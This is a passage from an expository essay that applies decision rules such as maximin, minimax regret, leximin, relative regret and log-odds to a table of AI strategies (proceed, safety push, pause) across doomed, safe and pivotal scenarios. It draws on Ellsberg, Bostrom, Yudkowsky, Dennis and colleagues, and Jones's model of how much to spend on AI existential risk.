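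The result is absurd for the running table, because Pause beats Proceed by 30 points in one pivotal scenario and by 60 in the other. Equal weighting avoids this result by violating the condition about merging. The theorem doesn't cover minimax regret, because Hurwicz's conditions concern rankings that don't depend on which other options are available, and minimax regret's ranking of two options can. That dependence is the main complaint against minimax regret, but it also lets the rule disregard doom without assigning probabilities.

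### The sure-thing principle

Savage's sure-thing principle is close to Milnor's axiom. The economist Daniel Ellsberg states it in terms of columns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), saying that a choice between two options must not depend on the payoffs in scenarios where both score the same.

Ellsberg gives one rationale for it. Suppose a person would choose Pause over the Safety push if they learned that the Doomed scenario was false. If they learned that it was true, they would have no reason to prefer the Safety push, since both options score 0. Since they would not prefer the Safety push in either case, they should not prefer it before they know whether the scenario is true. Savage knew of almost no other decision principle that people accepted so readily.

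According to Ellsberg, nobody who decides by regret can violate the principle, because a column of equal payoffs becomes a column of zeros. That is right when there are only two options, but with more than two, the payoffs must be equal for every option. A scenario where the Safety push and Pause both score 0 while Proceed scores 90 is therefore not futile, even though it is hopeless for two of the three options. The Safety push and Pause would each have a regret of 90, so both would look worse than Proceed, whose largest regret is 60.

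Ellsberg doubted that people always follow the principle, or that they should. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In the first choice, a person can bet on red or on black, and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random is that color. Yellow wins nothing either way. The second choice is the same except that yellow wins $100 either way. People very often chose red in the first case and black in the second, so their preference changed because of a column in which the two bets paid the same.

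The pattern makes sense if people prefer chances they know. Exactly 30 balls are red, but the number of black balls is unknown. Exactly 60 are black or yellow, but the number that are red or yellow is unknown. Ellsberg was reporting answers that colleagues and others gave to hypothetical questions, and he said that controlled experiments were needed. Still, a number of sophisticated people, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, kept to their choices after reflection.

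A dislike of unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's choices, gives an unusual reason for letting a futile scenario count. Suppose experts agree on the combined chance that AI is safe by default or that time decides, but not on how it divides between the two. The chance that a Pause ends well is then fairly well known, since a Pause does well in both scenarios. If the Safe by default column held extinction instead, that chance would depend on the unknown division, and someone who dislikes such uncertainty might prefer a Safety push. Anyone who finds that preference reasonable will not accept minimax regret in full, because under minimax regret the two bets tie in both of Ellsberg's choices, each with a largest regret of $100.

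Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, say that Milnor's column axiom has little intuitive appeal and replace it with one that the statistician Herman Chernoff had used. Under this axiom, the ranking of options should not change because there is some chance that the decision will be taken out of the decision maker's hands, with results that depend on the scenario but not on the option.

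Suppose that, instead of the two futile columns, each remaining scenario has a 50% chance that a rival settles matters first, for a payoff of 0 in Technique decides and 60 in Time decides. The entries become 10, 40 and 25 in Technique decides, and 35, 45 and 65 in Time decides. Maximin, which had picked Pause, now picks the Safety push because its worst payoff, 40, is the highest of the three. The largest regrets are halved to 30, 20 and 15, so minimax regret still picks Pause. The half of each scenario that no one can influence doesn't affect this choice, just as a whole futile scenario doesn't.

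### Bostrom's objection to maximin

A decision maker could break a three-way tie in some other way, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a worse problem in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). People cannot remove every risk of extinction. For example, a change in the state of empty space might have begun in a remote galaxy long ago and could reach the Earth at any moment, destroying everything. Extinction is therefore the worst possible result of every action, so anyone who follows maximin must choose the action that would bring the greatest benefit if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom argued that this would mean everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he thought implausible.

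To reproduce the argument in the running table, suppose that in the Doomed scenario the end comes on the same date whatever people do. Until then, those who proceed enjoy the products of AI, those who pay for a Safety push get somewhat less from them, and those who pause go without. Let the payoffs in the Doomed column be 2, 1 and 0 instead of 0, 0 and 0.

| | Doomed (changed) | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
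|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| Safety push | 1 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 1 | 40 |
| Pause | 0 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Maximin now picks Proceed, which gains 2 points in a scenario where everyone dies but gives up 60 points in each scenario where strategy matters. Hurwicz's rule also picks Proceed for every w below 1. Since the best payoffs are all 100, the ranking depends only on the worst ones.

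The regrets in the changed column are 0, 1 and 2. Pause has the regret of 2, but its regret in the Technique decides scenario is 30, so the maxima remain 60, 40 and 30 and minimax regret still selects Pause. Larger differences in a nearly futile scenario could change the choice.

If Pause instead delayed extinction, the column might be 0, 0 and 2, and maximin would favour Pause. Minimax regret also chooses Pause, but the agreement would be a coincidence, because maximin would be choosing it only for the few extra years before extinction.

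A defender of maximin could reply that Bostrom's cosmic accident does not need its own column in the table. Payoffs can be averages, so a tiny chance of the accident could slightly lower every entry, leaving no scenario in which extinction is certain. This works if people can roughly estimate the danger. It does not help with the Doomed scenario, because people disagree about whether AI can be controlled at all, and those who turn to maximin do so because they distrust any estimate.

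### Comparing second-worst cases

A well-known refinement of maximin is leximin, short for lexicographic maximin. It compares the options' worst payoffs and, if these are equal, goes on to the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until it finds a difference. Gustafsson traces it to a 1970 book by the economist Amartya Sen. On the original table, with each option's payoffs in ascending order, it works like this:

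| | Worst | Second worst | Third worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Safety push | 0 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Pause | 0 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

Under leximin, the zeros tie and Pause ranks higher on the second-worst payoff. An exactly futile scenario can never change a leximin ranking, because it adds the same number to every option's list. Leximin ranks two options by the lowest payoff that appears more often in one list than in the other, and adding the same number to both lists does not change which payoff that is. Leximin therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle, which maximin violates.

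However, leximin does not answer Bostrom's objection. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 in the Doomed column, the worst cases are no longer equal, so leximin selects Proceed at the first comparison and never reaches the scenarios in which the choice matters. A gap of a hundredth of a point would have the same effect. Since an AI strategy nearly always has some effect on life before a catastrophe, exact ties will be rare and the refinement will seldom help.

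Leximin also violates Milnor's axiom for columns that are not futile. Adding 30 to each payoff under Time decides in the original table gives 40, 60 and 100. The second-worst payoffs become 20, 60 and 50, and leximin switches from Pause to the Safety push, even though every option gained the same amount in that scenario.

Puppe and Schlag's work suggests a more drastic fix. They address the common objection that maximin focuses on the worst scenario however low its payoffs are. They show that when every possible payoff in the "bad" scenarios is below every possible payoff in the "good" ones, a person can satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin while ignoring the bad scenarios entirely. Suppose payoffs can range only from 0 to 2 in the Doomed scenario and from 10 to 100 in the other three. A person could then rank the options by their worst payoffs in those three and pick Pause.

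The axioms permit this but do not require it, because ordinary maximin also satisfies them. If the ranges overlap enough, the axioms no longer permit it, and Milnor's axioms together with one further condition leave maximin as the only rule. The repair also depends on a cut-off between good and bad scenarios, whereas the minimax-regret result depends on the sizes of the differences within each column.

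Minimax regret could borrow leximin's way of breaking ties. Gustafsson points out that minimax regret can fail to rank a weakly dominated option below the one that dominates it. Suppose the table included a badly run Pause that scored 60 instead of 70 in Time decides and was otherwise identical to Pause. Its regrets would be 30 in Technique decides and 10 in Time decides, so its largest regret would be the same as the well-run Pause's. Comparing second-largest regrets breaks the tie in favour of the well-run Pause. The futile columns still have no influence, because every regret in them is zero.

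## When a nearly hopeless scenario still changes the choice

Completely futile scenarios are probably rare, because some option will usually have at least a slim chance of averting catastrophe. Whether that chance changes the choice under minimax regret depends on how the regrets it creates compare with the options' regrets in other scenarios.

### How much regret it takes

In the running table, the largest regrets are 60 for Proceed, 40 for the Safety push and 30 for Pause. Write M(a) for the largest regret of option a in that table, and r(a, n) for its regret in a new scenario n. Once the analyst adds n, the largest regret of option a is

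max[M(a), r(a, n)].

A new scenario can therefore raise an option's largest regret but never lower it. Pause's largest regret is 30 before n is added, while the Safety push's is 40 and the remaining option's is 60. Another option can replace Pause as the minimax-regret choice only if Pause's regret in n is above 40. A regret between 30 and 40 would raise Pause's largest regret without changing the choice.

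The same reasoning works for any table with a single winner. Call the winner w. Another option a overtakes it if and only if

r(w, n) > M(a) and r(w, n) > r(a, n).

A new scenario n can unseat the winning option w only if w's regret in n exceeds the runner-up's largest regret in the existing scenarios. Here M(x) is option x's largest regret in the existing scenarios, and r(x, n) is its regret in n. A rival a overtakes w when max[M(a), r(a, n)] is smaller than max[M(w), r(w, n)]. Since w was winning, M(w) is already smaller than M(a), so a can overtake w only if r(w, n) exceeds both M(a) and r(a, n). The runner-up has the smallest M(a) among the rivals, so r(w, n) must exceed the runner-up's largest regret whichever rival overtakes w.

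Suppose the payoffs in the new scenario are 0 for Proceed, x for the Safety push and 0 for Pause. The table shows the results for x = 35 and x = 45.

| | Regret in new scenario, x = 35 | Largest regret | Regret in new scenario, x = 45 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 35 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Safety push | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Pause | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 |

When x is 35, minimax regret still selects Pause, which has a maximum regret of 35 against 40 for the Safety push. When x is 45, it selects the Safety push, by 40 to 45. If 100 stands for a guaranteed good future, an x of 35 gives the Safety push a better than one-in-three chance of saving humanity in a scenario where the other options have none. Choosing Pause gives up that chance, but minimax regret still favors it because the Safety push would lose 40 points if time decides. In the nearly futile column 0, 3, 1, Pause has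 a regret of only 2, which is far too small to change the choice.

An option's regret in a column cannot exceed the gap between the column's best and worst payoffs. A new column in the running table therefore cannot change the choice if its gap is below 40. This holds however many such columns are added, because the rule uses only each option's largest regret and does not add regrets up. Even a thousand new scenarios that each favoured the Safety push by 35 points would leave Pause in first place. Some people will see this as a defect, but it comes from the same feature that stops an analyst from changing the result by copying a column.

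The threshold depends on the rest of the table. If every payoff in the two pivotal columns were a tenth as large, the largest regrets would be 6, 4 and 3, and a column of 0, 5, 0 would be enough to make the Safety push the minimax-regret choice. A tiny chance of a payoff far above 100 could pass even the original threshold.

The option that benefits also doesn't have to be the best one in the new scenario. Suppose the new column is 50 for Proceed, 30 for the Safety push and 0 for Pause. Pause now has a maximum regret of 50, and Proceed still has its old maximum of 60, so the Safety push is chosen because its maximum is only 40. If the column were 50, 0, 0, the Safety push and Pause would tie at 50.

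### When success and failure are far apart

In some scenarios, outcomes divide clearly into success and failure, with only minor differences within each group. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proves a general guarantee for such cases. The paper is about training AI agents, including agents that navigate mazes, so an option is a policy, meaning a complete way for the agent to behave, and a scenario is one possible environment.

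Let every success have a payoff between S_min and S_max, and every failure a payoff between F_min and F_max, with F_max below S_min. Their theorem requires three things:

- S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max: successes differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max: failures also differ from one another by less than that gap.
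- Some option succeeds in every scenario in which any option succeeds.

Under these conditions, any option that minimax regret picks also succeeds wherever success is possible.

Let C be the gap S_min − F_max, and call the option in the third condition the reliable option. Where success is possible, the reliable option succeeds, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min. Where success is impossible, every option fails, so its regret is at most F_max − F_min. Both bounds are below C, so its largest regret is also below C. Any option that fails in a scenario where success was possible gets at most F_max when it could have had at least S_min, so its regret there is at least C. Its largest regret therefore exceeds the reliable option's, which rules it out under minimax regret.

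Dennis and colleagues illustrate how minimax regret differs from maximin with two options and two scenarios. Any payoff from 75 to 100 is a success, and any from −1 to 0 is a failure.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Option B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Scenario 2 is nearly futile because success is impossible there and the options differ by only one point. Maximin still picks Option A, which never succeeds, to avoid losing that point. Minimax regret picks Option B.

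The running table does not meet the conditions, because its payoffs are spread too evenly between 0 and 100. A version with sharper contrasts does:

| | Nearly doomed | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Safety push | 3 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Pause | 0 | 100 | 85 | 90 | 5 |

Here successes score from 85 to 100 and failures from 0 to 10, so the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is 75. Pause succeeds in every scenario where success is possible. Minimax regret selects it, although it does worst in the nearly hopeless scenario. Maximin selects Proceed, the only option that fails in both pivotal scenarios.

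People who compare AI strategies may doubt the third condition most. If Pause scored 10 instead of 85 in the Technique decides scenario, no option would succeed in both pivotal scenarios. The theorem would then give no guarantee, and the Safety push and Pause would tie, each with a largest regret of 80.

The condition on failures can also be challenged. It holds if extinction is about as bad as things can get, but some people think a future of lasting misery would be far worse. If Option B leads to such a future in Scenario 2, so that the −1 in the two-option example becomes −150, its regret there is 150. That is larger than Option A's regret of 100 in Scenario 1, so minimax regret switches to Option A. Scenario 2 decides the choice even though nobody can succeed in it, because the options differ so much in how badly they fail. Whether a hopeless scenario is safe to ignore therefore depends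 on whether all the options fail in roughly the same way.

The theorem also favours reliability over a higher average. Another example from Dennis and colleagues has five scenarios and six options. One option scores 75 in every scenario. Each of the other five scores 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the rest. If the scenarios are equally likely, those five average 80. Under any other probabilities, at least one of them still averages 80 or more. Minimax regret picks the reliable option anyway, because its largest regret is 25 and the largest regret of each other option is 100. Someone who trusts both the payoffs and the probabilities has no reason to give up at least five points on average. The guarantee is attractive to people who doubt the probabilities and think no number of successes makes up for a failure.

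### Splitting one slim hope into several scenarios

The threshold test assumes a fixed set of scenarios, but the analyst who defines them also decides which uncertainties to average into a payoff and which to split into separate scenarios. When the chance of success is small, this decision can determine which strategy minimax regret selects.

In one possible scenario, the Safety push and Pause each have a 10% chance of leading to the best future, and Proceed has none. The payoffs are 10 for the Safety push, 10 for Pause and 0 for Proceed. Proceed has a regret of 10 and the other two have none, so the column changes nothing. But the two chances could depend on different strokes of luck. The Safety push might work only if a large research programme happens on an unexpected shortcut, and Pause only if governments use the extra years to reach an agreement that nobody now foresees. If these two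 events never happen together, the analyst could write three columns instead of one.

| | Shortcut exists (10%) | Agreement possible (10%) | Neither (80%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Safety push | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Once the analyst adds these columns to the running table, all three options have a largest regret of 100, the most the scale allows. Minimax regret therefore can't choose between them, just as maximin couldn't with the Doomed column. The 10% chances in the headings don't enter the calculation, so the result would be the same if each stroke of luck had a one-in-a-million chance.

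Comparing second-largest regrets would break the tie in favour of Pause, whose next regret is 30, against 40 for the Safety push and 100 for Proceed. This helps only when the tie is exact. If the future that follows the agreement were worth 95 instead of 100, the Safety push's largest regret would be 95 and it would beat Pause, whose largest regret would still be 100. The choice would then depend on a five-point difference between two improbable successes rather than on the pivotal columns.

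Splitting a column can never lower an option's maximum regret. When an analyst averages several columns, the best average payoff is at most the average of the best payoffs, since different options may be best in different columns. An option's regret in the averaged column is therefore at most the average of its regrets in the separate columns, so its regret in at least one of them is as large or larger. How much larger depends on whether the options succeed in the same cases. If the same lucky event would save humanity under both the Safety push and Pause, the split columns are 0, 100, 100 and 0, 0, 0. Only Proceed has any regret in these columns, and Pause still has the lowest maximum regret in the full table.

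This problem also arises in scenarios that are not hopeless. In Technique decides, the Safety push's 80 and Pause's 50 could also be chances of success, and if the two outcomes are independent, Pause will sometimes succeed when the Safety push fails. An analyst who gives such cases their own column will record a regret of 100 for the Safety push. If an analyst refuses to use probabilities and can imagine, for each option, a world where it fails and another succeeds completely, every option will have a maximum regret of 100. Minimax regret is therefore useful for AI strategy only if there are probabilities inside its columns.

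*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* keeps 100 scenarios separate and averages only over parameters for which the literature offers probability distributions. The scenarios combine five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two assumptions about when technology can start removing more carbon than people emit, and five estimates of the damage from warming. The choice of what to average over is partly a matter of convenience, because it also keeps the calculation manageable. If each set of parameter values were its own scenario, a policy's largest regret could only stay the same or increase.

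The preferred policy depends heavily on whether the 100 structures are assigned probabilities. With the structures kept separate, minimax regret favours a policy that ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Giving them equal probability and maximising average welfare instead favours a policy that reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

A workable rule for AI would be to average a slim chance into the payoff when people can roughly agree on its size, and to give it a separate column only when they can't. In the example above, an analyst who puts the chance at 10% already has an estimate good enough to show that it is small. Someone who believes the chance could equally be 0.1% or 60% has a better case for separate columns, but those columns should be labeled "the shortcut is unlikely" and "the shortcut is likely", because a column in which the shortcut certainly exists overstates what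 anyone knows.

### Regret as a share of the best payoff

Savage's regret is a plain difference, measured in points. Some people think that differences should count in proportion to what was possible, so that turning one chance in ten thousand into one in a hundred is a big achievement. They could use relative regret:

relative regret of a in s = r(a, s) / [max over b of u(b, s)].

In the running table, Pause's largest relative regret is 30 / 80, or 38%, in the Technique decides scenario. The largest is 40 / 70, or 57%, for the Safety push and 60 / 70, or 86%, for Proceed, both in the Time decides scenario. Pause has the smallest maximum, so it is still the choice.

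Suppose another scenario has a payoff of 1 for the Safety push and 0.01 for both Proceed and Pause. Proceed and Pause each have a regret of only 0.99 points there, far below the threshold of 40, so plain regret still selects Pause. But each loses 99% of the best payoff, which raises its largest relative regret to 99%. The Safety push's largest relative regret stays at 57%, so relative regret selects the Safety push.

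The threshold test also works with relative regret, but the threshold is now 57%. A new scenario can displace Pause only if Pause achieves less than 43% of the best payoff there, however small that payoff is. With payoffs of 0, x and 0, Pause has a relative regret of 100% for any positive x. When x is zero, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and the sensible convention is to record no regret because every option did equally well. So an exactly futile scenario has no influence on the choice, while one with a billionth of a point at stake can determine it. Two such nearly futile scenarios, one favouring the Safety push and the other Pause, would give every option a relative regret of 100%.

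Relative regret also treats good and bad futures differently. If the options score 100, 99 and 97 in a scenario that is nearly safe by default, the largest relative regret is only 3%. If 100 is added to each payoff in the nearly hopeless column, making them 100.01, 101 and 100.01, the relative regret of Proceed and Pause falls below 1%. This violates Milnor's axiom that adding the same number to every payoff in a column must not change the ranking. The result also depends on where the analyst puts zero, and people who think that some futures are worse than extinction will not agree on that.

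*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* uses Robust Decision Making and calculates regret as a plain difference, which it calls the classic definition and traces to Savage. But its main analysis values consumption by its logarithm, and the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the numbers. Halving consumption per person therefore reduces welfare by the same amount in a poor future as in an equally populous rich one. So an analyst who uses plain differences may have already chosen between plain and relative regret by choosing a payoff scale.

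Other researchers in that field have used other measures of robustness, and the climate researchers also try average regret. This selects nearly the same policy as minimax regret until 2050, which they take as a sign that the form of regret matters little, especially in the near term. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the option with the smallest average regret is always the one with the highest average payoff. An option's average regret is the average of the best payoffs in each scenario, which is the same for every option, minus the option's own average payoff. The policy that maximises average welfare directly was not among the 100 candidates, but it should do at least as well on average regret as any of them, and it takes almost three decades longer to end emissions.

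Average regret adds regrets up, so many nearly futile scenarios with small regrets could together outweigh one scenario with a large regret. The thousand columns with a gap of 35 could not do this under minimax regret.

### Log-odds and the logistic success curve

Yudkowsky has offered the best-known case for counting small improvements to a tiny chance as large ones. It relies on log-odds. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. For a chance p,

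log-odds = log₂[p / (1 − p)].

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which is 4 bits. Going from 0.01% to 1% multiplies them by 101, which is about 6.7 bits.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains why such a scale might be natural. Amber has invested in a drone company whose head takes no interest in security. She asks Coral, a security expert, to help, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that success often follows a logistic curve, on which effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. Good advice might improve this project's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. A project starting with a 15% chance would be on the steep part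 of the curve, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

If Coral is right, the curve helps explain why hopeless scenarios are nearly futile. Suppose a Safety push is worth 4 bits in every scenario. Where the chance of survival is otherwise 20%, the push raises it to 80%, so the regret of not doing it is 60 percentage points. Where the chance is otherwise 0.01%, the push raises it to about 0.16%, so the regret is only 0.15 points, even though the work is just as good. Coral concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they cannot save.

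Yudkowsky later used the same scale to make nearly the opposite recommendation, under the slogan "death with dignity". According to Jeffrey Ladish's summary in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the position is that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for aligning AI, and that the right thing to do is to maximise the log-odds of survival by aiming at "dying with dignity". Yudkowsky published the proposal on 1 April, but he endorsed a colleague's comment that only the title and the last answer were jokes. He argues that people struggle to care about an effort that doubles a chance of almost zero. If they measure progress in bits of log-odds, that effort earns as much credit as raising a chance from 50% to 67%.

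Measuring regret in log-odds gives the Safety push the same advantage as relative regret did. The table shows each option's largest regret before and after adding the column of 0.01, 1 and 0.01, with payoffs read as percentage chances of survival. Log-odds are infinite in columns where every option scores 0 or every option scores 100, so regret there is again set to zero by convention.

| | Plain regret, before | After | Relative regret, before | After | Log-odds regret, before | After |
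|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 60 | 60 | 86% | 99% | 4.4 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Safety push | 40 | 40 | 57% | 57% | 2.4 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Pause | 30 | 30 | 38% | 99% | 2.0 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Choice | Pause | Pause | Pause | Safety push | Pause | Safety push |

When regret is measured in log-odds, a new scenario can displace Pause as the choice if the Safety push would make the odds of survival at least about 5.5 times as good as Pause would, however poor those odds are. Coral's fivefold improvement, worth 2.3 bits or 0.0004 percentage points, is slightly too small. If the Safety push had that advantage over Pause in a new scenario, Pause would still win, with a maximum regret of 2.3 bits against 2.4 for the Safety push. A sixfold improvement would change the choice.

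Yudkowsky treats counting bits as a guide for the steps toward the real aim, which is the highest chance of survival. In a reply to a critic, he compared it to a gambler's rule of betting only a fraction of the available money. Such a gambler refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of losing it all, because other chances to bet will follow. Similarly, if people expect many more opportunities to improve the odds, none of which would add many percentage points by itself, small multiplications of the odds now are what eventually bring them to the steep part of the curve.

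Log-odds also help people who disagree about the overall danger talk to each other. Suppose a research success leads an optimist to lower the chance of doom from 20% to 10% and a pessimist to lower it from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, the optimist has moved ten times as far. In log-odds, the optimist has moved 1.2 bits and the pessimist 1.0 bits, so they roughly agree about how much the research achieved.

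None of this supports using log-odds to measure regret in a table of whole strategies. The gambler's argument concerns steps in a long sequence, with later opportunities still to come. Each entry in the running table is the chance of survival once a strategy has run its course, so it should already account for any later opportunities. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and one strategy gives survival chances of 1% and 20% in them while another gives 0.01% and 80%. The first strategy is ahead by 2.7 bits of log-odds in total, but it gives humanity only about a 10% chance of survival overall, compared with 40% for the second.

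Maximising average log-odds can also lead someone to turn down a better chance of survival. A coin toss that decides whether the chance is 0.1% or 1% gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the average of its two log-odds (base 2) is −8.3, against −7.6 for the certain 0.5%, so someone who averages log-odds over the outcomes of the toss would choose the certain 0.5%. If they worked out the overall chance before the toss, they would choose the toss. Learning more about the prospects can therefore look harmful to them, because the information might reveal a very low chance, which greatly reduces the average log-odds. Savage objected to Wald's rule because it could make a free test worthless, and averaging log-odds could make a free test seem worth avoiding.

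Ladish has a different objection. He grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that maximising log-odds is right, but he finds the talk of dignity demotivating and doubts it would help him maximise them. He proposes thinking like a losing card player who plays for "outs", the cards that could still win the game.

Planning around the outs, the remaining ways to win, resembles the way minimax regret handles a futile column, and Yudkowsky himself warns against a version of it. Someone may defend a doubtful scheme by saying that if it can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so people should act as though it will. He replies that people who reason like this do it repeatedly, each time assuming away another unwelcome fact. After three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance. He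 adds that the schemes are often harmful and take resources from people trying to improve the odds in the world as it probably is.

The doubtful scheme's supporter also assumes, without showing it, that every other option fails in every scenario where the scheme fails. Scenarios where this is true are futile, and ignoring them does no harm. But usually some other option would still have had a chance in a few of the scenarios where the scheme fails. If the supporter deletes a scenario in which Pause would have scored 60 and the scheme 0, this removes a regret of 60 from the scheme's row, and the scheme may win only because of the deletion.

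## Counting the cost of acting where action achieves nothing

The running table leaves out what the options cost. Suppose AI turns out well whatever anyone does, and a government spends heavily on safety research. The best option was to spend nothing, so the government's regret is the money it wasted. The same holds if everyone dies whatever anyone does. A scenario with a fixed outcome is therefore futile only if the options also cost the same.

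Write V for the value of the ending and k(a) for the cost of option a. The payoff of a is V − k(a), the cheapest option has the best payoff, and the regret is

r(a) = k(a) − [min over b of k(b)].

In a futile scenario, the value of the outcome, V, is the same whether or not anyone acts, so it cancels when regret is calculated. A wasted million therefore causes the same regret whether the future holds extinction or goes very well, provided the money was worth the same to the people who gave it up.

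### One costly option against doing nothing

Suppose there are two options, Act and Do nothing. Acting costs c in every scenario and brings a gain of b only in the pivotal one. With payoffs measured from the result of doing nothing, the table is:

| | Fixed ending | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −c | b − c |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If b is larger than c, Act has a regret of c in the scenario with the fixed ending and none in the pivotal one. Do nothing has a regret of b − c in the pivotal scenario and none in the other. Minimax regret favours acting when c is less than b − c, which means

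b > 2c.

Expected value needs the probability p of the pivotal scenario. Acting gains p × b on average and costs c for certain, so expected value favours acting when

p > c/b.

With c = 1, b = 10 and p = 5%, the two rules give different answers. Acting risks a regret of 1 and doing nothing risks a regret of 9, so minimax regret favours acting. But acting gains only 0.5 on average and costs 1, so expected value favours doing nothing until the probability reaches 10%. Someone who trusts the 5% estimate has no good reason to follow minimax regret here. The case for it is stronger when the probability is known only to lie between 2% and 30%, because that range includes the 10% threshold. But minimax regret would still favour acting if the probability were one in a million, which is hard to defend.

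If effort can be divided, minimax regret favours a compromise. Let e be the share of the full effort, and suppose that costs and gains are both proportional to it. The regret is e × c in the scenario with the fixed ending and (1 − e) × (b − c) in the pivotal one. Raising e increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

e = 1 − c/b.

In the example, that is 90% of the effort, with a largest regret of 0.9 instead of 1. Under these assumptions, expected value recommends either full effort or none unless p is exactly c/b, because if the first unit of effort is worth its cost, so is the last. The 90% figure assumes that the gain is proportional to the effort. If a safety programme achieves nothing until it is complete, 90% of the effort would leave a regret of 9.9 in the pivotal scenario, and full effort would be the better choice.

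### Costs in the running table

Suppose pausing costs 45 points in the Safe by default scenario, because it holds back the benefits of AI for years, and the Safety push costs 5. The payoffs in that column become 100 for Proceed, 95 for the Safety push and 55 for Pause. The regrets are now:

| | Doomed | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
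| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety push | 0 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Pause | 0 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 45 |

The winner changes from Pause to the Safety push. By the threshold test, Pause stops winning once its regret in this column exceeds 40, so it would still have won with a regret of 35. Proceed is no longer weakly dominated, since it is now the best option in one scenario.

A critic might ask why pausing should lose 45 points only if AI is safe. If both deductions applied in all four columns, the largest regrets would be 55 for Proceed, 5 for the Safety push and 70 for Pause, which would become the worst of the three.

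Still, a pause should usually do more harm in a safe world, where it delays the benefits of AI, than in a doomed one, where it delays extinction. The harm is the same in both worlds if it consists of money that people give up before they learn how things will end. It is greater in the doomed world if extinction comes on the same date under every option, because people then make the sacrifice in the only years they have left, whereas in a safe world they would have a long time to recover.

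### Spending before anyone knows the outcome

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

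In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives. If people spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−kx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and k measures how effective spending is. Jones sets k according to how much of the removable risk a year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He counts only people alive now.

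In the formula, the world is doomed with probability (1 − φ) × δ₀, pivotal with probability φ × δ₀, and safe by default otherwise. In the baseline, these probabilities are 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%. People pay for the spending in all three scenarios but benefit from it only in the pivotal one.

Jones finds that the best level of spending depends on the removable risk, φ × δ₀, and not on the unavoidable risk. A 1% risk that is half removable and a 5% risk that is one-tenth removable justify the same budget. The doomed scenario adds nothing to the gains from spending, as under minimax regret. But if the total risk is held fixed, a higher chance of doom leaves less risk to remove and so reduces the budget.

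His calculations give these results:

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then drew the uncertain parameters at random 10 million times. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the draws. In most of those draws, the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

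The two-option rule provides a check on the baseline figure. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, halves the removable risk, so in a pivotal world it is worth half of $10 million, or $5 million. The threshold c/b is 85,000 / 5,000,000, or 1.7%, and the pivotal probability is only 0.5%. Smaller sums do more per dollar, but even the first dollar is worth spending only if the pivotal probability is at least about 1.2%. On these numbers, spending nothing maximises expected value.

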